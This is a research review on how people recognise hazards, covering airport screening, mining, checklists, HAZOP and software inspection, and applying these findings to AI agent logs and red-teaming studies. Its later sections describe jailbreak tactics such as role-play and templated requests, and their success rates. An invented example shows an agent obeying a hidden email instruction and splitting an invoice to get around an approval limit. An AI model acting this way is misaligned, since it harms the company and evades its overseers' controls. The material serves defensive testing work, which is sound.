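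The study's main purpose was to find which measure of sensitivity works for this task. A good measure should stay the same when people only become more willing to report. But d′ fell under the stricter instruction, from 2.25 to 2.01 for trained items and from 1.63 to 1.27 for new ones, which would wrongly suggest that the officers had become worse at telling weapons from harmless objects.

The trouble is that d′ assumes an equal spread of evidence for harmless and dangerous cases. Some weapons are obvious and others are very hard to see, so dangerous bags probably vary more. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also reporting a measure called d<sub>a</sub>, which allows for this:

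d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread of the harmless cases divided by the spread of the dangerous ones. If the spreads are equal, s is 1 and the formula gives d′. With s at 0.6, a value from earlier research, d<sub>a</sub> hardly changed between the two instructions. It was 2.03 and 2.08 for trained items, and 1.28 and 1.19 for new ones. The stricter instruction had made officers more likely to suspect an item, but no better at telling dangerous items from harmless ones.

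The same correction matters for the student experiments because false alarm rates differed between groups. When applied to Gonzalez and Madhavan's averages, the corrected formula gives about 1.5 for students who trained on five categories and about zero for the other two groups. The advantage of varied training therefore does not depend on using the usual formula. However, the right value of s is uncertain, especially for people who can barely do the task.

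The eye-tracking data agree with those from the knife experiment. When working as usual, the officers looked at 71% of the trained items and 74% of the new ones, so their higher miss rate on the new items came from failing to recognize them.

Most of the new items were new examples of familiar kinds, so the gap does not measure how well officers find kinds of hazard they were not trained on. Training may not explain the whole gap either, because every officer saw the same trained items and the same new ones, and the new ones may have been harder to see. In a second experiment, 124 officers searched for guns, knives, bombs and explosives that were all missing from their training software. They found 70%, with 7% false alarms, well above the 58% found for new items in the first experiment. A fairer design would make each item familiar to some officers and new to others.

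Better training can narrow the gap for objects that resemble the trained ones. Researchers followed 372 screeners at two European airports for six months. About half of them spent some 20 minutes a week on a program that began with easy views of each weapon and added rotation and clutter as they improved. The researchers tested everyone on pairs of similar-looking weapons, only one of which was in the program's library. After three months, screeners using this program had improved roughly three-quarters as much on weapons outside the library as on those in it. The other screeners used conventional programs with fewer images and improved slightly at one airport and not at all at the other.

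Detection improved most for bombs. At first, screeners had much more trouble detecting bombs than guns, but after six months with the adaptive program they detected both about equally often. People rarely see bombs in daily life, so screeners had more to learn about them from training. But each weapon outside the library looked like one inside it, so screeners may have recognized the new weapons by their resemblance to familiar ones. The results do not show that they would recognize a bomb of a very different design.

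### Training miners on poor views

Miners rarely see a hazard clearly, because mines are dark and dusty and equipment blocks part of the view. But safety courses often use well-lit photographs with the hazard in plain sight. Kowalski-Trakofler and Barrett (2003), in *The concept of degraded images applied to hazard recognition training in mining*, tested whether miners would learn more from pictures as unclear as what they see underground. The idea came from military research, in which people who practised on partly hidden targets became better at identifying hidden ones.

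The study included 82 miners from ten refresher classes in three US states. Each class saw 11 slides for five seconds each, and a specialist then discussed the hazards in them. Some classes saw clear views, such as a close-up of a foot inside a loop of cable. Others saw cluttered scenes in which the foot was one of several hazards. In the test, miners looked at ten more slides and named the hazards they noticed.

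Miners who had trained on the unclear pictures found an average of 14.0 of the 34 hazards (41%), compared with 11.8 (35%) for the others, so both groups missed more than half. The researchers removed three other hazards from the test, all miners without safety glasses, because only the classes with unclear pictures had seen that hazard in training.

The benefit is less certain than one might expect from a comparison of 82 people. The researchers alternated the two courses by class and did not test the miners beforehand, so a few unusually good classes could have produced the difference. False alarms also didn't count against the score, so miners who had practised on cluttered scenes may have scored higher partly because they were more willing to name things.

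Injuries fell at two mining companies after they adopted the method. In Alabama, the rate went from 18.9 per 200,000 hours of work in 1994 to 17.2 in 1995, when the training began, and 12.0 in 1996. In Illinois, it fell by 27% between 1995 and 1996. But managers in Alabama became more involved in safety at about the same time, and the Illinois mine had introduced a stretching programme. Kowalski-Trakofler and Barrett acknowledge they cannot separate the effect of the training from these changes.

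None of these studies tested people on new kinds of hazard. The miners were learning to see familiar dangers under bad conditions, which is a different skill from recognizing unfamiliar ones. The classroom study compared two courses and had no untrained group. Training may sometimes add little. *Identify the Influence of Risk Attitude, Work Experience, and Safety Training*, another study of mineworkers, found that training on specific hazards did not affect how well workers recognized hazards, but their attitude to risk and safety-related work experience did.

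A short extract from an agent's log with the harmful step highlighted is much like the close-up of the foot in the cable. It shows log readers what the harm is but gives them no practice in finding it among thousands of ordinary steps. Training on whole logs might help, though the mining results suggest that the gain would be modest and mainly for harms the readers already know.

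## Whether checklists and prompts widen or narrow the search

A team that has no time to train its testers can give them a checklist or prompts instead. The simplest aid is a list of specific hazards, such as "leaks personal data". A more general list gives sources of harm, such as electricity or pressure on a building site, and the user works out the hazards. Other aids give the user a procedure for asking questions about each step of a process, without naming any hazards.

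| Aid | User receives | User does | User produces | Tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific list | Named hazards, often with examples | Checks the material for each one | An answer for each entry | Anything without an entry |
| General sources | A short list of things that can cause harm | Asks what each source could do here | Hazards in the user's own words | Harm from sources that are not listed or that the user knows little about |
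| Question procedure | A set of words and a description of the process | Applies each word to each step | Possible departures from the plan, with causes and consequences | Harm that occurs when everything goes to plan |

### A list with missing branches

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978 on whether people notice what is missing from a list. They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure (here, a car that would not start) to its possible causes. The full diagram had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus one for all other problems. Some students saw the full diagram, and others saw it with three branches removed. All of them estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

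Students with the full diagram put 39 of every 100 failures under the starting system, ignition and mischief, and about 8 under "other". Students whose diagram lacked those three branches would have needed to put about 47 under "other" to fully account for the missing causes. They put only 14 there and assigned most of the difference to the branches they could see. For example, they attributed 43 failures to the battery, compared with 26 among students with the full diagram.

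The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average.

| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share "other" should have had | Part of the gap noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | | |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
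| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

The last column is the increase in "other" divided by the share that the missing branches had in the full diagram. On this measure, the mechanics noticed two to three times as much of the gap as students who saw the same shortened diagram, although Slovic and his co-authors call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. The mechanics still overlooked more than half of the gap, and their groups were small.

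The instructions had warned everyone that the branches probably did not cover all the possibilities, but this warning and a line marked "other" were not enough to make people allow for what was missing.

Slovic and colleagues explain the result by availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The word "ignition" on a diagram reminds people of ignition faults. Without that label, they have to think of those faults unaided, and "other" gives no hint of where to start. The shortened diagram also left no gaps where branches had been removed, so it looked as complete as the full one.

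Some of the students may have noticed more than these figures suggest. A student who was shown no ignition branch could reasonably have counted a loose cable under "battery", which would move part of the missing share to a visible branch. The students were also making estimates, and people who underestimate "other" might still recognize an ignition fault if they came across one.

A second study found the same pattern, and people who saw a shortened diagram also thought that starting failures of all kinds were less likely. If the same is true of AI testing, a team with a short list of harms may both overlook the unlisted ones and consider the system safer than a team with a longer list would.

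### Whether a list makes people worse at finding the rest

In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested lists on a task closer to a tester's than the one in the car experiment, which did not ask anyone to find a fault. They randomly divided 90 advanced medical students into four groups, each of which worked through six simulated patient cases. Two groups had a list of 17 possible diagnoses for the patient's main complaint. The list included the correct diagnosis in half of their cases.

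Students who had a list diagnosed 75% of cases correctly when the answer was on it and 43% when it was missing. A control group with no list got 49% right. The difference between 43% and 49% could easily be due to chance.

The list therefore helped students a great deal with the diagnoses on it, and there is no clear evidence that it made them worse at finding the others. A list may narrow people's search less than the car experiment suggests, but this one did not widen it. The students also knew that every patient had something to diagnose. AI testers lack that advantage, so a tester who has checked every entry on a list and found nothing can reasonably conclude that there is nothing to find.

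### Ten sources of energy

The energy method is based on the idea that every safety hazard involves the possible release of energy. The Construction Industry Institute's *Strategies for Improving Hazard Recognition* uses ten sources: gravity, motion, mechanical, electrical, pressure, temperature, chemical, biological, radiation and sound. Before starting a job, a crew takes each source in turn and asks what could release it. For gravity, the crew might name a load on a crane or a worker on a roof, and for pressure, a gas cylinder or a hydraulic hose. The crew ends up with a list of the day's hazards and a plan for controlling them.

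In *Enhancing Construction Hazard Recognition and Communication with Energy-Based Cognitive Mnemonics*, Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner (2013) tested a programme built on this method with six crews, three at each of two sites in the United States. Researchers noted which hazards each crew discussed before a four-hour work period. Two safety managers and a researcher then watched the work and recorded the hazards the crew encountered. The crew's score was the share of those hazards it had identified in advance.

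Every crew worked as usual for the first six periods. One crew at each site then started the programme, a second started two periods later, and the third two periods after that. If a new site manager or an accident in the news had made everyone more careful, all three crews would have improved at the same time. Such events would not easily explain a jump that comes when each crew starts the programme. The observers were there from the beginning, so their presence does not explain a later jump either.

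To estimate the effect, the researchers projected each crew's earlier scores forward and compared the projection with its score after the programme began.

| Site | Crew | Projected score | Score with the programme | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular construction | Structural | 40% | 66% | 26 |
| Modular construction | Electrical | 39% | 70% | 31 |
| Modular construction | Piping | 39% | 77% | 38 |
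| Power plant | Civil | 40% | 55% | 15 |
| Power plant | Piping | 30% | 53% | 23 |
| Power plant | Equipment operators | 46% | 64% | 18 |

Before the programme, crews identified an average of 38% of hazards. The programme raised this by a weighted average of 31 percentage points. The unweighted average of the six gains is 25 points, and every crew at the power plant gained less than every crew at the other site.

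The list of energy sources was only one part of the programme. Supervisors also received a scale for rating their safety meetings on nine points, such as whether every crew member contributed. The top rating required them to finish the meeting where the crew would work and to review any missed hazards at the end of the day. A crew that meets beside an open trench is more likely to mention the trench, with or without the list. The experiment is good evidence that the whole programme worked, but it can't show how much the list contributed.

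The score also ignored false alarms, so part of the gain could come from a greater readiness to name hazards.

Hallowell and Hansen (2016), in *Measuring and improving designer hazard recognition skill*, came closer to testing the list by itself. They asked 17 designers to find construction hazards using only design documents. About a quarter of the hazards did not show in the documents, and the designers found an average of 51% of the rest. A brief introduction to the energy sources increased their recognition by 27%, which would bring it to about 65% if the increase is relative.

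### Three interventions and the hazards that stayed hidden

The programme for safety meetings was one of three interventions that the Construction Industry Institute's researchers tested with the same staggered design. In another, small groups of workers explored a virtual industrial plant, named the hazards and their energy sources, and learned which they had missed. In the third, crews recorded hazards before and during the job on a magnetic board with a symbol for each energy source.

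Each intervention had six crews. The virtual plant raised scores by 20 to 44 points, with an average of 30. The board raised them by an average of 24 points at the planning stage, or 30 including hazards that crews added during the work, before anyone was exposed to them. Returning to the prompts during the job therefore helped a little more than using them only at the start.

Albert, Hallowell and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical measurement and improvement of hazard recognition skill*, reanalyzed the data from these experiments, which covered 103 workers and more than 3,000 hours of observation, to see which kinds of hazard the crews had found. Because the analysis uses the same data, it does not independently confirm the earlier results.

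Before the interventions, crews were best at recognizing gravity, motion, mechanical and electrical hazards and worst at recognizing temperature, chemical, radiation and biological hazards. The last four remained the least recognized afterward. Apart from temperature, this broadly matches the pattern in the photographs that Uddin and colleagues used. The crews had the word "radiation" in front of them throughout, but a prompt like this only helps people who know enough to recognize the hazard, such as that a welding arc gives off ultraviolet light.

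Oguz Erkal, Bowley and colleagues (2025), in *CSRA Annual Safety in Practice Report*, tracked injuries at 27 companies in the Construction Safety Research Alliance, 14 of which had adopted the Energy Wheel, a version of the energy method. The adopters' rate of recordable injuries fell by 0.43 from an average of 1.00, relative to the other companies. The researchers treat this as a correlation, because companies that adopt the wheel often change other things too.

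The same report found that the injury rate rose by 0.35 at companies that had begun to look for other ways to measure safety, and it attributes the rise mainly to more honest reporting. That may well be right. But the rate could also fall because people report less, so a lower rate does not show that workers recognized more hazards.

### Hazards the prompts do not name

Whether these gains include hazards that the prompts don't name depends on what counts as naming. The prompts used general terms such as "chemical" and "pressure", and none mentioned concrete dust or a hydraulic hose. The crews had to connect the general terms to the particular things in front of them, so they found many hazards that were not on any list. In this sense, prompts that name general sources of hazards widen the search in a way that a specific list cannot.

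The experiments provide almost no evidence on whether the energy method makes people better or worse at noticing hazards that fit none of the ten sources. The sources are meant to cover every physical hazard on a site, and experts seem to use the same categories when they write answer keys. In the example photograph from Albert and colleagues' study of the fatal-four hazards, each of the eight hazards has an energy label, such as "Chemical – Concrete dust". Scoring people against a key made up entirely of energy hazards measures only how well they find those hazards.

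A crew could also face a danger that doesn't obviously involve energy, such as a supervisor's instruction that two people understand differently. A crew that has worked through all ten sources may feel it has covered everything, as people did with the shortened diagram of the car.

Researchers could test whether the list narrows the search by removing sources from it. Half of the crews would get all ten sources, and the other half would get eight, without pressure and sound. If the second group recognized fewer pressure and sound hazards than crews with no list, the list would be narrowing their search. None of the trials described here included this comparison.

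The energy method works as well as it does partly because physics limits the ways a building site can injure someone. An AI agent can harm a customer by lying, which involves no release of energy, and nobody has shown that any short list of sources covers the harms an AI system can cause. A team that writes such a list should expect it to have gaps.

### Asking how each step could go wrong

Chemical engineers often have to look for hazards in a plant that nobody has run before. In the 1960s, engineers at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries developed a procedure for this, the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP.

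A HAZOP team usually includes people who designed the plant and people who will run it. They divide the plant into sections and write down what each is supposed to do, such as pumping solvent into a tank at ten litres a minute. The leader then combines a guide word with a quantity such as flow, temperature or pressure. The usual guide words are "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as", "part of" and "other than".

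For "more flow", the team asks what could make the pump run too fast, whether the tank would overflow, and what would stop it. For "reverse flow", they ask whether the tank could drain back into the supply pipe. For "as well as", they might ask what would happen if water entered along with the solvent. The team records the causes, consequences and existing safeguards for each departure that seems possible, along with anything that still needs to be done.

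HAZOP guide words don't come from a record of past accidents, so they can lead a team to a failure that none of its members has seen. But the team still has to recognize the failure as dangerous. For example, the guide word "as well as" may prompt a team to ask what happens if water gets into a solvent, but only a chemist may know that water makes that solvent give off a toxic gas.

Teams using the procedure also assume that the design itself is safe. If the design puts a fume vent near a walkway, the plant can harm people even when every flow and temperature is as intended. Teams usually consider one departure from the design at a time, so they may overlook two small ones that are dangerous only in combination.

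To measure what share of a plant's hazards a HAZOP finds, you would need a full list of those hazards, which is what the team is trying to produce. Comparing two related procedures gives some idea of how much one study can leave out. For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) ran two workshops about a clinic for patients on blood thinners. In one, participants used a "what if" technique, which is similar to HAZOP but quicker. In the other, they went through the clinic's work step by step and asked how each step could fail.

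The "what if" workshop identified 61 risks and the other identified 72. Fewer than half of the risks from either workshop also came up in the other. Together, the workshops therefore found more than 100 different risks, of which the "what if" workshop found at most about 60% and the other at most about 70%. These risks also overlapped little with those the clinic already knew about from staff interviews and investigations of past incidents.

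Part of the difference arose because the two workshops defined the scope of the problem differently. Even so, a team that ran only one of them would have had a long, convincing list that missed dozens of risks.

### Reading from an assigned perspective

Software inspection is closer to reading an agent's log, because inspectors look for defects in an existing document. In a traditional inspection, everyone has a checklist with questions such as "Does every variable have a starting value?" In perspective-based reading, each inspector takes the role of someone who will use the document and does part of that person's job. For example, an inspector in the role of a tester writes test cases from a specification and finds a gap when the specification gives no expected result for one of them.

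Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (2001) compared the two methods in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-Experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-Based Reading of Code Documents*. Sixty professional developers at Bosch Telecom took part in an initial study and two repetitions. Teams found more distinct defects, with less effort per defect, when their members read from different perspectives than when they used a checklist.

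A reader with an assigned role might miss hazards outside it. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested this in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, with 48 graduate students in teams of three. They used a forerunner of the method, in which each reader had a procedure for finding one class of fault. Readers with a procedure found more of the faults it was designed for than other readers did, and no fewer of the other faults. Students with a general checklist did no better than students with no aid. Replications by other researchers gave mixed results, so the advantage over checklists is uncertain.

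Giving each reader a different task may help mainly because their misses then overlap less than those of readers who share a list. If one person reads a log as the customer and another reads it as the company's accountant, they have different reasons to stop at an odd step. The inspection experiments support this only indirectly, because their readers were looking for software faults and already knew that a contradiction or a missing value was a fault.

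### An illustration with email and payments

This invented example shows what each aid would lead a tester to look for. A small company has an agent that reads its inbox, matches invoices to orders, pays invoices under £1,000 without asking, and emails each supplier a confirmation.

The tester's specific list covers hidden instructions in emails, leaks of personal data, payments to fraudsters, and abusive language. The list of general sources, written for this example, contains money, information, access to other systems, and promises made in the company's name. For the question procedure, the tester applies the seven HAZOP guide words to each of the agent's four steps.

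| Failure | Specific list | General sources | Guide words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in an email makes the agent pay a stranger | Yes | Yes, under money | Yes, "other than" at payment |
| The agent attaches the payroll file to a confirmation | Yes | Yes, under information | Yes, "as well as" at confirmation |
| The connection drops and the agent pays an invoice twice | No | Yes, under money | Yes, "more" at payment |
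| An invoice goes to the spam folder and nobody pays it | No | Unlikely, since the agent does nothing | Yes, "no" at reading |
| The agent splits a £1,500 invoice in two to avoid asking for approval | No | Possibly, under money | Yes, "part of" at payment |
| The agent tells a supplier that the company will renew its contract | No | Yes, under promises | Possibly, "as well as" at confirmation |
| The agent follows its rule to pay large suppliers first, and a small one runs out of cash | No | Unlikely | No, since nothing departs from the plan |

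The guide words do best here, but a different choice of failures would have changed the result. If the agent had insulted a supplier, a tester with the specific list would have known to look for that immediately, while one with the guide words might have spent an hour on payments first.

They also take the most work. Applying seven words to each of four steps produces 28 combinations, many of which aren't useful. A log with 3,000 steps would produce 21,000, so a tester would have to apply the words to each type of step rather than to every step. By comparison, a tester can keep four specific hazards in mind while reading the whole log.

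None of the three aids easily leads a tester to the small supplier that runs out of cash. A tester who read the log from that supplier's point of view would probably think of this hazard, because a supplier's first concern is when it will be paid.

A tester may not recognize a failure even when an aid has suggested it. In the log, a double payment may be two ordinary lines hundreds of steps apart, each with the correct amount and account. A tester who has written down "paid twice" has a reason to compare them. The split £1,500 invoice is harder to recognize, because a tester who finds the two payments must also know about the £1,000 limit and see that the agent has evaded it.

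## How instructions, pay and team membership steer AI red-teamers

The organizers of a red-teaming exercise decide beforehand what to ask for, whom to recruit and what to pay for. These decisions affect which harms testers encounter, and therefore which ones they have a chance to recognize. Researchers have measured how such choices change what red-teamers try and how often they succeed, but only a few of the results bear on whether red-teamers recognize what they see.

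### Leaving the choice to the tester

Open-ended instructions seem well suited to finding unlisted harms, because no list narrows the search. Anthropic tried them early on, with models much weaker than today's. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks that 324 US crowdworkers made on the company's chat models. The workers saw a few example topics but could choose their own. At each turn, the model gave two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one, without being given a definition of harm.

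The attacks clustered around familiar harms anyway. Reviewers gave each attack in a random sample of 1,000 up to two of 20 topic tags. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent misconduct such as lying and cheating. The tags came partly from content moderation guidelines and published lists of harms, so reviewers could only tag a new kind of harm as "other". They used that tag often, but the count doesn't show whether the workers had found new kinds of harm or just odd examples of known ones.

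The crowdworkers' attacks had some gaps that are easy to see in hindsight. The models had trained partly on computer code, but the researchers found no attacks that asked for a harmful program. Anthropic staff, testing informally, found that one model would produce offensive text when asked to play a malevolent character, an attack missing from the crowdworkers' data. But role-play is a way of provoking harm rather than a kind of harm, so the workers may have elicited the same offensive text in other ways.

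The workers also searched less widely than the number of attacks suggests. About 50 of them made about 80% of the attacks. Anthropic paid most workers a fixed sum for every five conversations. Some saved time by reusing a template that asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for a given group.

Workers and reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Agreement on their five-point ratings was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. In some attacks, workers asked for instructions for making a bomb or a drug. Ganguli and colleagues were not sure that the workers knew enough to judge whether the answers were dangerous, and a worker without that knowledge can elicit a dangerous answer without being able to recognize it.

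### Assigning what to test

Organizers can instead decide in advance what each tester will try. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that Google DeepMind used with 225 red-teamers. A program assembled each instruction from up to five parts: the rule the model should break, how hard to push, what kind of user to imitate, a topic of the tester's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group. For example, a tester might have to pose as someone looking for entertainment and gently push the model to stereotype Hispanic men.

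The testers held 8,360 conversations, spread fairly evenly over the groups, which allowed comparisons between combinations of race and gender. The model was more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about some combinations than the separate effects of race and gender would predict. An open-ended exercise might easily have had too few attacks on each combination to show this.

Weidinger and colleagues also compared what different exercises cover. They took up to 4,000 conversations each from STAR, from Anthropic's crowdworkers and from the DEF CON exercise, and added conversations that real users had flagged because a Google system behaved in a way they didn't want. A program then sorted all of them into 20 groups by similarity of content, and reviewers gave each group a label. These are the shares for five of the groups:

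| Content | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Refusals and questions about AI training | 3% | 18% | 1% | 11% |
| Gender and race bias, mainly about women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13% |

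The categories in the last two rows make up 44% of what users flagged, but about 1% or less of each red-teaming exercise. Anthropic's workers and the DEF CON participants had more freedom than the STAR testers, but they still concentrated on a few kinds of content that differed from what troubled users.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much harm the exercises missed. Users may have flagged many answers for being useless rather than harmful. They could also upload files, which the STAR testers could not. And conversations were grouped by topic, so sound and dangerous medical advice would be in the same group. But the gap is so large that at least some of the failures users encountered were probably of kinds that no one in the three exercises was looking for.

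Assigning combinations can't close this gap by itself, because the program only combines entries that someone has written. If nobody lists bookkeeping among the uses to imitate, no instruction will lead a tester to an agent that pays an invoice twice. STAR gave testers a little room to go beyond their instructions. They chose the topic, and afterwards they had to report whether the model had broken any rule besides the assigned one. This report could catch a harm that the tester was not assigned, but only if the policy had a rule against it, because the form had no place for other harms. An organizer can see as little sign of a missing row in an evenly filled grid as there was of the missing branches in the shortened fault tree.

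Adding rows and columns also has drawbacks. The researchers stopped at five parts because people can keep only so much in mind, and they warn that restrictive instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise.

### What the wording changes

STAR and Anthropic's exercise used different testers and different models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the instructions. Feffer and colleagues isolated that effect, but they used AI models instead of human attackers.

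They took five instruction texts from real exercises with human testers and had a model rewrite each one to target physical harm, psychological harm or loss of autonomy at three levels of detail, producing 45 instructions. For physical harm, the least specific version named only "physical harm", the next named loss of life, and the most specific asked for step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin. The same model wrote 100 attacks for each instruction, refined them, and tried each on five target models. Of the 22,500 resulting attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model rated each response on a ten-point scale, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

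| Property of the instruction | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Least specific about the harm | 18.3% |
| Moderately specific | 16.1% |
| Most specific | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

Average attack success dips in the middle of the specificity scale because the average combines harms that followed different patterns. For physical harm and loss of autonomy, success fell steadily as instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. On GLM-5.2, the best-guarded target, 13.9% of attacks succeeded under the vaguest instructions about physical harm, but only 5.3% succeeded when the instructions named ricin. Since each harm had only one highly specific version, these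 figures partly measure how well models guard against three particular requests.

Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied specificity, but they did not randomize examples and definitions. Whether a prompt had either depended on which of the five source texts it came from, and the averages imply that about two of the texts had examples and about two had definitions. Other features of those texts could therefore explain the difference.

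People may also respond differently from the AI attackers. The researchers suggest that definitions lowered success because formal wording about harm can trigger a model's safety training. A human tester has no such training and might find a definition helpful. The pattern did hold when the researchers used a stronger model as the attacker and when they used it as the target.

Switching to a different harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as switching to a different model under test (1.31). A low count of psychological harms may therefore mean that a model is safe, or that the instructions directed red-teamers to other harms. Readers often can't tell which, because some red-teaming reports don't describe the instructions.

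None of these figures measures recognition of new harms, because the judge scored only compliance with the harmful request. Adding examples might raise the success rate on a listed harm while making human testers less likely to notice an unlisted one, but nobody has tested this.

### Paying people for novelty

Anthropic's workers had a financial reason to repeat themselves, so paying people to find something different might help. *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (Walter, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, reports two online experiments on this idea, with 521 participants in April 2025 and 554 in July. Each participant had three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, an old model with weak safeguards, and tried to make it produce harassing text. An OpenAI moderation tool scored every reply for harassment from 0 to 1.

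The computer also gave every reply a novelty score. An embedding model represented the reply's meaning as a list of 1,536 numbers, which were used to measure its distance from the most similar earlier reply by anyone in the same group. Scores ranged from 0 for a near-copy to 1 for something quite different. Earlier replies in the same chat were excluded, so people could refine an attack without a penalty.

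In both experiments, half of the participants saw only the harassment score, and their bonus for each chat depended on the most harassing reply. The others saw both scores, and their bonus depended on the product:

bonus = fixed amount × harassment score × novelty score

In April, the novelty score in this formula ran from 0 to 1, so novelty pay could never exceed ordinary pay. In July, 1 was added to the score, so novelty pay was always at least as high as ordinary pay. For example, a reply with a harassment score of 0.6 and an April novelty score of 0.4 earned 60% of the fixed amount under the ordinary rule. Under the novelty rule, it earned 24% in April (0.6 × 0.4) and 84% in July (0.6 × 1.4). If novelty pay had done badly only in April, low earnings could have explained the result.

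These are the average scores for the best reply in each chat, which is the one with the highest product of harassment and novelty (on the 0-to-1 scale):

| | April, ordinary pay | April, novelty pay | July, ordinary pay | July, novelty pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Product | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

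Novelty pay reduced harassment by 28% in April and 22% in July, and the replies were hardly more novel. The novelty group also scored lower on the product of harassment and novelty, even though only that group had a reason to raise it.

People paid for novelty wrote a slightly wider range of messages. The average distance of a message from the centre of its group's messages rose by only 0.3% in April and 0.2% in July. These differences are statistically reliable, but they didn't appear in the model's best replies.

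Novelty pay looks better when harmless replies are excluded. Among replies with a harassment score of at least 0.5, average novelty was 0.42 with novelty pay and 0.40 or 0.41 without it. Walter takes this as a sign that the incentive works once an organizer sets a minimum level of harm. But people who reach that level while also seeking novelty may already be better red-teamers, so random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are comparable.

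Laziness doesn't seem to explain the result, since both groups sent between nine and ten messages per chat in July. Walter suggests that pursuing two goals at once was too demanding, and that the novelty score showed people how unusual a reply was but not where to look next.

*Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025), an earlier draft of the study, also compares costs. For the same total bonuses, novelty pay produced more novel harassment than ordinary pay in April and less in July. Much of this difference comes from the payment rules, which made novelty pay cheaper in April and more expensive in July.

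The participants' choice of tactics may have mattered more than how they were paid. A classifier found hate speech in 37–48% of the chats, but chats that used hate speech or other direct approaches, such as insults, had average harassment scores of only about 0.2 to 0.35. Chats with role-play averaged 0.52 under ordinary pay and 0.44 under novelty pay in April. Chats in which people asked for more or nastier versions averaged over 0.55, though people would mostly ask for a nastier version after the model had already said something nasty.

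The main limitation for untrained hazards is that red-teamers could earn a bonus only if the reply contained harassment. A reply with dangerous medical advice but no insult earned almost nothing. The novelty score was higher for replies that differed more in meaning from earlier ones, so an insult about sport scored well after several insults about politics. The experiments therefore tested whether pay leads people to find new examples of a known kind of harm. Paying people to find unlisted kinds of harm would require a judge who can recognize them.

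### Who does the testing

Background affects what people notice. In the STAR exercise, some of the people who judged the conversations belonged to the demographic group under attack and others did not. Members of the group said that the model had broken the rule on hate speech in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. (The paper also gives combined rates for outsiders of 30% in one place and 39% in another, neither of which fits its separate figures.)

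The two groups also tended to object to different things. Members more often flagged indirect references to their group and supposedly flattering stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to flag a model that let a user's offensive remark pass without comment. These patterns come from reading a sample of the judges' written reasons, so they are less certain than the percentages.

This is some of the most direct evidence that changing who reads AI conversations changes which harms get reported. It doesn't show that one group was more accurate, because without an answer key, the members' higher rate could reflect either greater sensitivity or a looser criterion. Weidinger and colleagues argue that people have special authority on what is hateful towards their own group. That is reasonable for hate speech, but such authority would not help with a hazard like a doubled refund.

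Testers who tried to provoke harm against their own group succeeded about as often as outsiders did. People from the affected groups reported more harm when they judged the conversations, but a team that chose testers by attack success would have seen no reason to include them.

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) assigned backgrounds to an AI attacker instead. The attacker rewrote up to 150 harmful requests, either by the usual method of varying the type of harm and style of attack, or by that method plus a persona, a short description of an imaginary person. The table shows averages over six target models. "Variety" measures how few words the rewritten prompts share, from 0 to 1.

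| Persona | Attack success rate | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist | about 21% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.63 |
| Experts invented to suit each request | 22.3% | 0.63 |
| Ordinary users invented to suit each request | 16.0% | 0.67 |

The expert personas raised the success rate, while the ordinary ones mostly added variety. But the expert descriptions also named a motive and a set of skills, so expertise may not explain the higher rate. A model playing a yoga instructor can draw only on what its training data contains about yoga instructors, and Deng and colleagues say the personas are sometimes stereotypical. Their results therefore don't show that real yoga instructors would make poor red-teamers. A wider vocabulary also doesn't prove a wider range of harms.

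The researchers also gave the tool to 11 people who test AI systems for a living, and these testers wrote their own personas. All of them expressed surprise at the prompts it produced and said they would not have thought of those directions. One tester wrote a persona of a product designer and got a prompt requesting a speech against the needs of disabled people, so that the designer could spend less time on accessibility, and the prompt worked.

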